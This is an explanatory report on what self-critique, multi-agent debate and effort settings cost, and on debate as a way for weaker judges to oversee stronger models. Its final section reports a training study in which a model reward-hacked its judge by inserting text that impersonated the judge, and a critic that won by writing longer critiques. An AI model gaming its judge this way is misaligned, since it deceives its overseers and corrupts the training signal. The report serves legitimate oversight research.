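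Over 120 experiments, the trained models outperformed a single untrained agent by 4.8% on average, and the paper describes them as "only slightly worse" than the full debate. Average gains were 4 to 6% on the kind of task used for training and 1 to 3% on others. Gains were smallest on medical questions, which depend more on factual knowledge.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from debate. In the main experiments, Qwen3-32B taught models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and small models can often learn from a larger model's ordinary solutions. The main baselines were a single agent and the full debate, with no comparison to a model trained on the same number of correct answers that the teacher wrote independently. That comparison matters because debate seldom beats a vote over independent answers.

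A model can also learn from debates among copies of itself. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that models trained this way were more accurate under tight token limits and, with no limit, wrote responses 22 to 36% shorter than the original models' responses. Models trained on debates with 256 tokens per response kept their gains when allowed 512, so the gains did not come only from finishing within the limit.

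Distillation saves computation only if the trained model answers enough questions. The nine-call debate in the earlier example generates 2,700 tokens and a single answer generates 300, so each question answered without a debate saves 2,400. Debating 7,500 training problems would take about 20 million generated tokens, and the model would have to answer roughly 8,400 questions to save that many. The computation used for training the model also raises that number, as do any extra samples the user needs to make up for lost accuracy.

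## What do the strongest current models spend on checking, and what do they gain?

Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring public model in November 2026, takes an average of 44 minutes and costs an average of $27 per task at its highest setting. Two slightly older models made most of their gains well below the top setting. It is unclear how much of the extra work is checking, because these settings change everything the model writes. Findings from small models about the cost of checking should apply to strong models, but findings that small models judge answers badly may not.

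### Settings for effort

Customers usually control how much a current model reasons by choosing an effort level. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, lists five levels for Fable 5.2: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. In November 2026, most Claude models defaulted to high, while Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 defaulted to medium. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five names for that model, and Google Cloud offers low, medium and high for Gemini 4. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI recommends starting at medium and going higher only if the improvement is worth the time and tokens.

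In what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, the model determines how long to think about each question. The effort level makes longer or shorter thinking more likely but does not set a fixed number of tokens. Developers could set a thinking budget in tokens for some earlier Claude models, but Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return an error if a request includes one, according to Anthropic's support pages. Developers can still cap the total output, but a low cap may cut off the answer.

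According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's service, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort and always thinks before answering at high effort. The model therefore chooses whether to think, which the researchers in the previous section tried to train models to do with control tokens.

According to its price notes, OpenAI charges the same per-token rates at all reasoning levels unless otherwise stated, so higher effort raises the bill only by using more tokens.

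### What higher effort gains

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. The version introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Many of its tasks require a model to use tools over a long series of steps.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* scored the model 38 at low effort, 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. Each increase in effort added fewer points than the one before, and the one-point drop from xhigh to max could easily be noise.

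The table combines these results with those from an older version of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 1, and from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which rank models by how often one beats another. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July ratings, and The Decoder reports the cost at each level. The last column shows the extra cost per task divided by the extra points.

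| Model and test | Change in effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, index, November | Low to xhigh | 38 to 50 | $4.47 to $10.85 | 53 cents |
| Fable 5.1, index, November | Xhigh to max | 50 to 49 | $10.85 to about $13 | No gain |
| Fable 5.1, index, September | Xhigh to max | 65 to 66 | $2.72 to $3.76 | $1.04 |
| Opus 5, AA-Briefcase, July | High to xhigh | 1606 to 1693 | $10.41 to $14.26 | 4 cents |
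| Opus 5, AA-Briefcase, July | Xhigh to max | 1693 to 1720 | $14.26 to $17.79 | 13 cents |

The $13 figure is an estimate based on the stated 2.9-fold range in cost between levels. Costs per point are comparable only within one test. Fable 5.1's top-effort score fell from 66 to 49 between September and November because the index changed.

For Opus 5, each Elo point gained from xhigh to max cost three times as much as one gained from high to xhigh. Moving from high to xhigh added 87 points, so on the usual Elo scale xhigh would be expected to win about 62% of comparisons with high. Moving from xhigh to max cost another $3.53 per task and added 27 points, so max would be expected to win about 54% of comparisons with xhigh.

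In the September results, Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million tokens to complete the whole index at low effort and 143.7 million at max. It scored eight points higher at max, with eleven times as many tokens. About 4% of the output came from other Claude models, which take over when a safety filter flags a request.

Anthropic's advice fits these results. Its effort guide recommends starting Fable 5.2 at high effort, which already provides most of the gain in capability, and describes the gains above that level as uneven. According to the guide, max effort often improves only a little on xhigh and is best kept for measuring the model's limits or for rare tasks where time and cost do not matter.

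### The wait and the bill at maximum effort

Fable 5.2 scored 65 points in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Each task cost $26.54 and took 44.1 minutes, while the median time for comparable models was 12.9 minutes. In a separate speed measurement, Fable 5.2 took 232 seconds to begin its answer and then wrote about 103 tokens per second. If it generated reasoning tokens at the same speed, it produced about 24,000 of them before the answer began. Fable 5.1 at low effort began after 2.3 seconds, but effort isn't the only difference between the two models.

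Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. This shortens the wait for long chains of thought and critiques, which cannot be split into parallel pieces.

In long agent sessions, a comparison that counts only written tokens leaves out a substantial part of the cost. Across the index, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, about 103 read for each one written. At $40 per million output tokens, the writing would cost $11,000. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, reading costs $8 per million tokens, or $0.20 per million from the cache. Even if every token came from the cache, the reading would cost $5,660, about a third of the total.

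Switching to a newer or cheaper model can make more difference than changing the effort level. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below its GPT-6 Astra, with both at max effort, but cost $0.72 per task instead of $3.26. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Before adding a round of critique to an older model, it is worth checking whether a newer one gives a better answer for less.

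### Effort and checking are different things

A higher effort level may lead a model to check its work more, but it also changes how much the model plans, how many approaches it tries and how often it uses tools. According to Anthropic's guide, effort affects all the tokens in a response, including tool calls and explanations, even when thinking is off. The rise from 38 to 50 points is therefore the combined effect of all this extra work.

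According to the guide, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model for high-volume work, is more likely to skip a check, skip a search or stop early when it runs long agent prompts at low effort. Any of these could cause a wrong answer, so comparing scores at low and medium effort would not show how much skipping the check affected the score.

An experiment to measure the effect of checking has to remove the checks and leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, as Long and colleagues tried to do with Qwen3-8B. Customers of commercial models can seldom do this, because the provider controls the reasoning and does not always return it. But they can add a separate review after the answer and measure how many errors it corrects and how many it introduces.

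More reasoning also cannot supply every missing fact. On a test of factual knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time when it did not know the answer (its "hallucination rate"), even at max effort. In these cases, a search tool or a database would help more than rechecking the guess.

### The price of one more review

Suppose Fable 5.2 has finished a 200,000-token coding session, and a developer has it write a 5,000-token review of the work. If the review continues the same conversation, the model can read the session from the cache for 4 cents. Writing the review costs 20 cents, so the total is 24 cents.

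A reviewer that starts in a fresh conversation has to read the session at the full price of $1.60, bringing the total to $1.80. It may still be the better choice, since Verma found that small models tended to repeat a failed program when they could see it. The developer can reduce the cost by giving the new reviewer only the changed files. If these take up 10,000 tokens, the review costs 28 cents, almost the same as a review in the original conversation.

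These totals assume that the reviewer reads everything once and uses no tools. If it makes twenty tool calls in the original conversation, it may have to read the 200,000 tokens from the cache each time, adding about 80 cents.

On supported platforms, developers can change Fable 5.2's effort level between messages without losing the cache. They could therefore have the model write code at medium effort and raise the level only for the review, though the higher level would affect all of the model's reasoning during the review, not just the checking.

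### Several attempts in parallel

Some products explore several ideas at once. According to TechTarget, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, did this and then revised and combined the ideas before answering. This is closer to mixture-of-agents than to a simple vote, because the final answer can draw on several attempts.

The 2025 versions of Deep Think suggest that more reasoning time helped. InfoQ (2025) reports that an advanced version, which reasoned for hours, solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The version released to subscribers reasons for less time so that it can answer faster, and Google rated it at bronze level on the same problems. But the two versions were not identical, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of parallel attempts.

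A good single model can come close to a parallel mode. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, solved 77.1% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96 per task, less than 10 percent short of the score of Deep Think, a parallel mode. Whether Deep Think's higher score is worth paying for depends on how much more it costs per task.

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with parallel attempts, which it called parallel test-time compute, and a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that the model outperformed everyone who had taken the company's two-hour engineering exam. This compares the model with people, so it does not show how much the parallel attempts improved on a single attempt.

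### A loop for writing proofs

Critique suits mathematical proofs because two correct proofs rarely match, so the best one cannot be chosen by vote. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that writes proofs, reviews them and uses the reviews to write better ones.

The researchers first trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. A verifier could learn to give the right score for an invented reason, so they also trained a second verifier to judge whether the listed problems were real. They then trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work, rewarding it for good proofs and accurate assessments.

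For the hardest problems, the final model does both jobs in a search with four steps:

1. It writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reviews, giving priority to reviews that found a problem.
3. For each pair, the model writes a new proof that tries to fix the problems in the review. The new proofs join the pool.
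4. The search repeats the selection and rewriting up to 16 times, or stops when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews.

With this method, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students.

Nearly all the calls are reviews. The first step takes 64 calls to write proofs and 4,096 to review them. Each later round produces up to 512 proofs, and if each one gets 64 reviews, the round takes up to 33,280 calls. A search that ran for all 16 rounds could make more than half a million calls for one problem. The search stops much sooner on easier problems, but on a hard one it uses far more computation than any of the critique loops tested on small models.

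Requiring a proof to pass every review is much stricter than requiring it to pass a majority. Suppose a proof has a flaw that each of 64 independent reviews has a 10% chance of detecting. A majority vote would almost always accept the proof, but its chance of passing all 64 reviews is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. If each review has only a 1% chance of detecting the flaw, the proof passes them all 53% of the time. If the model can never detect the flaw, the proof always passes, and adding reviews doesn't help.

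False alarms have the opposite effect. If each review wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, that proof has only about a 4% chance of passing all 64 reviews. The search can make up for this by generating more correct proofs, but that takes more computation.

### What a proof checker adds

A formal proof checker such as Lean replaces those 64 judgments with one mechanical test that gives the same result every time. If the checker accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended.

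That confirmation is easy for a short, familiar theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In testing before their November 2026 release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, formalized the proof in 30 hours. Mathematicians can check the one-line statement and let the program check the long proof. A theorem that depends on many new definitions takes more care to confirm, because an error in any of them could change what the theorem means.

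Most of the work is writing the proof in enough detail for a program to check, including steps that a human reader would fill in. An informal proof is often shorter, but a reader has to trust the reviewers. When the answer matters, the extra writing can replace thousands of reviews that could all miss the same flaw.

### How far do the small-model results carry over?

Most of the controlled comparisons in earlier sections used models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their methods of accounting for computation and time apply to larger models too. A critique can't begin until the answer is written, debaters have to read one another's work, and revision improves accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces.

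The last condition is harder for a strong model to meet, because it has few wrong answers to correct. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 missed only three of the 60 competition problems, so even a perfect critique or vote could have added only three right answers. These problems are too easy to show which method is better for such a model.

The small models' weak judgement is less likely to carry over to current models. In Mirzaei's experiments, the advantage of counting answers over letting the model choose one had nearly disappeared at 7 billion parameters, and GPT-5 judged olympiad proofs far more reliably than Llama-3.3-70B did. The DeepSeek search also depends on a model judging its own proofs, which would be pointless if the model accepted nearly all of them. A current model may therefore gain more from self-critique than the small ones did, at least on tasks where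 its first answer is often wrong.

Limits on context should also matter less. Fable 5.2 can process a million tokens at once. If five copies each wrote 24,000 tokens of reasoning and then read the other four chains, each would read 96,000 tokens, less than a tenth of its limit. At $8 per million tokens, this reading would still cost 77 cents per copy, compared with 96 cents for writing another 24,000 tokens. Passing on only the conclusions would be much cheaper, and in the experiment by Hao and colleagues it worked almost as well.

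Copies of a strong model will probably still share many mistakes, which limits both voting and debate. Strong models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be those that all the copies make.

The biggest difference between small-model studies and current models is the kind of work involved. The studies mostly used questions with one short answer, where voting was the method to beat. Much of the work current models do is writing code, preparing documents and using tools, and two good results seldom match exactly. The realistic alternatives to critique are therefore a fresh attempt, a set of tests or a judge that chooses among several attempts. Results that favor voting over critique on mathematics do not settle which of these is best.

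The effort figures also don't show whether higher effort beats several cheaper attempts at the same total cost, because Artificial Analysis only compares effort levels with each other. In the November results, one run of Fable 5.1 at max effort cost about as much as three at low effort and scored 11 points higher than a single low-effort run. Three low-effort attempts with a good way to choose among them might have closed part of that gap. The comparison by Yang and colleagues is closer to a fair test, since it includes a current frontier model and counts the judge's calls, but the competition problems leave that model little room to improve.

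## What does adversarial debate cost when its purpose is to inform a judge?

Adversarial debate uses more model computation than a single answer, but it can be worthwhile if it saves the judge's time, which is scarcer. Unlike the cooperating copies in earlier sections, the two models defend opposing answers, and the debate succeeds if a judge who knows less, or is less capable, picks the right one. Debate has helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When judges could see everything, a single critique helped about as much as a full debate.

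### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

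A debate can be short because each turn narrows the dispute. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice then has to state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After about 30 such steps, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

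In theory, a judge with limited time can settle a very large class of problems by judging a debate, but the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computation. To save human time and computation in practice, Irving and colleagues suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most of the debates, and that a trained agent could answer users without a debate.

### Checking one step of a long argument

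*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates designed for agents with limited computation. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than the work of doing the task, even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

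The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One model does the review and explains each decision, such as leaving out a study with flawed methods. If the other model objects to leaving it out, human raters assess only that study. Because raters may disagree, the first model must predict what share of them would call the study flawed, and it wins if its prediction is close enough.

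When judgements vary in this way, the theorem also requires that small changes in the raters' answers have a limited effect on the result. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows as K², so the method saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

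A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol tests whether the debater's prediction is within 1/600 of the true share. This takes about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, according to the protocol's formula, 192 × (150K)² × log 100. Better constants might reduce this number, but the theorem only describes how the number of judgements grows and doesn't estimate how many a real debate would need.

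The theorem also requires that the debaters predict human judgement accurately and that those judgements be reliable on average. The protocol also involves questioning separate copies of the debaters, which cannot coordinate their answers. Most importantly, the debater has to write out a complete argument that people could check in full if they had the time.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits the judge must read. For a calculation with s simple logical operations, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million operations. The judge reads Bob's pointer to one operation, the result Alice claimed for it and its two inputs. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computation. Bits are also only a rough guide to time, since one yes-or-no judgement about a study's methods could take an hour.

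### When neither debater can find the error

Writing out a whole argument takes a lot of computation. The prime-counting debate avoids this by expanding only the disputed part, but a dishonest debater can exploit that shortcut. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can quickly test the number and find that it is not prime, but he would have to factor it to know which range to dispute, and that could take far too long.

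In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make Bob's job easier by having him estimate the probability that each part of Alice's argument is true. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false but neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice then can't reliably identify a large error in his estimates, so she gains little by hiding the flaw.

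This protection makes it harder for Alice to win with some true arguments. If a conclusion depends on all of 100 steps, a 1% doubt about each could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about the whole. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a few flawed studies would not change the majority. Bob's protection against false arguments does not depend on stability. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

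For very stable arguments, the debaters' computation grows more slowly than the length of the full written argument. But it includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each stage. This factor is 128 with two parts and more than 10 billion with ten. Like the 2023 result, this theorem is better evidence about which debates could work than about how much computation they would take.

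### A judge who cannot see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments, along with quotations that a program had verified. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time.

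| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The comparison between debate and consultancy was fair by one important measure, because both limited the transcript to 900 words. Debate had six arguments of up to 150 words, and consultancy had three of up to 300. The models wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive, so the total number of words they wrote was also similar.

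The median story was about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words, so the judges read less than a fifth as much text as the story contained. Human judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements across all the methods and phases of the study, an average of at least nine minutes each. Reading a story at 250 words a minute would take about 20 minutes, so the judges probably saved much less time than the difference in length suggests. Letting human judges question the debaters took extra effort and did not improve accuracy.

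Whether that saving justifies the computation depends on how the debate is run. Suppose each of six arguments takes 5,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and the debaters reread the story for each one. At the Claude Opus 5.5 rates used earlier, the debate costs about 80 cents, less than one minute of a judge's time at $50 an hour. Writing 16 versions of each argument would raise the cost to about $10, or 12 minutes of the judge's time, which could cancel the saving.

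A language model judge with access to the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, far more often than after a debate. If the judge can read the source in a reasonable time, debate may therefore be a poor substitute for reading it.

### A judge with the same information

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, using 128 questions from each and about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on every kind of task. When the answer was in an article hidden from the judge, debate also gave higher accuracy than the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B.

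When the debaters had no article hidden from the judge, debate's advantage over the judge answering alone mostly disappeared. On text questions in mathematics, logic and other subjects, debate helped GPT-3.5 but made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after reading a debate between copies of itself. Debate uses far more computation than having the judge answer alone, even in the comparisons where it did worse.

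Consultancy is a weak baseline when the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the adviser chose which answer to defend. Judges tended to accept that answer whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they rejected more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones.

Debates that required less writing did about as well. Cutting three rounds to one had no significant effect, and neither did having debaters write one version of each argument instead of choosing among four.

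### One critique in place of a debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler form of debate on programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One model proposes an answer, a critic may agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. The consultancy baseline has no critic.

The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

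| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

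The first three gains are statistically significant, and the size of the Qwen gain depends on the judge's prompt. In those pairs, the critic recognized right answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic had little or no advantage, and the judges often just summarized its claims. Before running debates, a developer can measure on a sample of questions whether the critic recognizes right answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

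Rebuttals added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening did as well as those who saw the full debate, and in the first three pairs the two kinds of judge agreed on 94 to 99% of verdicts. A full debate takes six model-written texts before the verdict: the answer, the critic's initial position and four speeches. Consultancy, which gives the judge one-sided advice, takes three, and an answer with one critique takes two. A single critique can therefore use less computation than consultancy and still give the judge better information.

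The researchers tried to match compute only on programming, by adding a second consultant, and left the matched comparison on the puzzles for future work. They conclude that the second consultant did not close the gap with debate. For the larger Qwen pair they report a difference of 2.1 points (p = 0.24), but the main text leaves unclear whether this is the gain from the second consultant or debate's remaining lead. If it is the lead, debate was not significantly better at equal compute for this pair.

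### People and models as judges

Debate may help people more than it helps weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read up to 600 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but barely changed after consultancy (from 51.3% to 48.8%).

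The direct comparison is less certain than those changes suggest. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, although the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of each held a wrong general belief about their topic. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, which gives the nine-point difference in final accuracy a margin of error of about 15 points.

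Adding judges helped if they voted independently. When judges' verdicts were combined, with more weight given to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But each judge has to read the debate, so three votes take about three times as much human time as one. Discussion was a worse use of that time, as accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% when groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate.

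Using models as judges would save people's time, but the effect of debate on accuracy varied by model. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who automates the judging therefore needs to compare the chosen model's accuracy with and without a debate.

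### Paying for debate during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method, its original purpose. The study trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rewarded solutions it rated correct. In the debate version, the same model was also trained to write critiques, and it received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution.

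The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the known answers produced an accuracy of 77.3%.

For every solution, the researchers sampled eight verdicts from the judge and averaged them. Debate added a critique, and it needed more training steps because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. The two methods therefore did not use equal computation, but more training would not have helped the baseline, whose accuracy was already falling. The researchers used the same judge for both methods, so the result does not show whether a stronger judge would have been a better use of the extra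 computation.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. A rebuttal from the solver gave no advantage with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. With the rebuttal, training with this weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as ordinary debate with the standard one.
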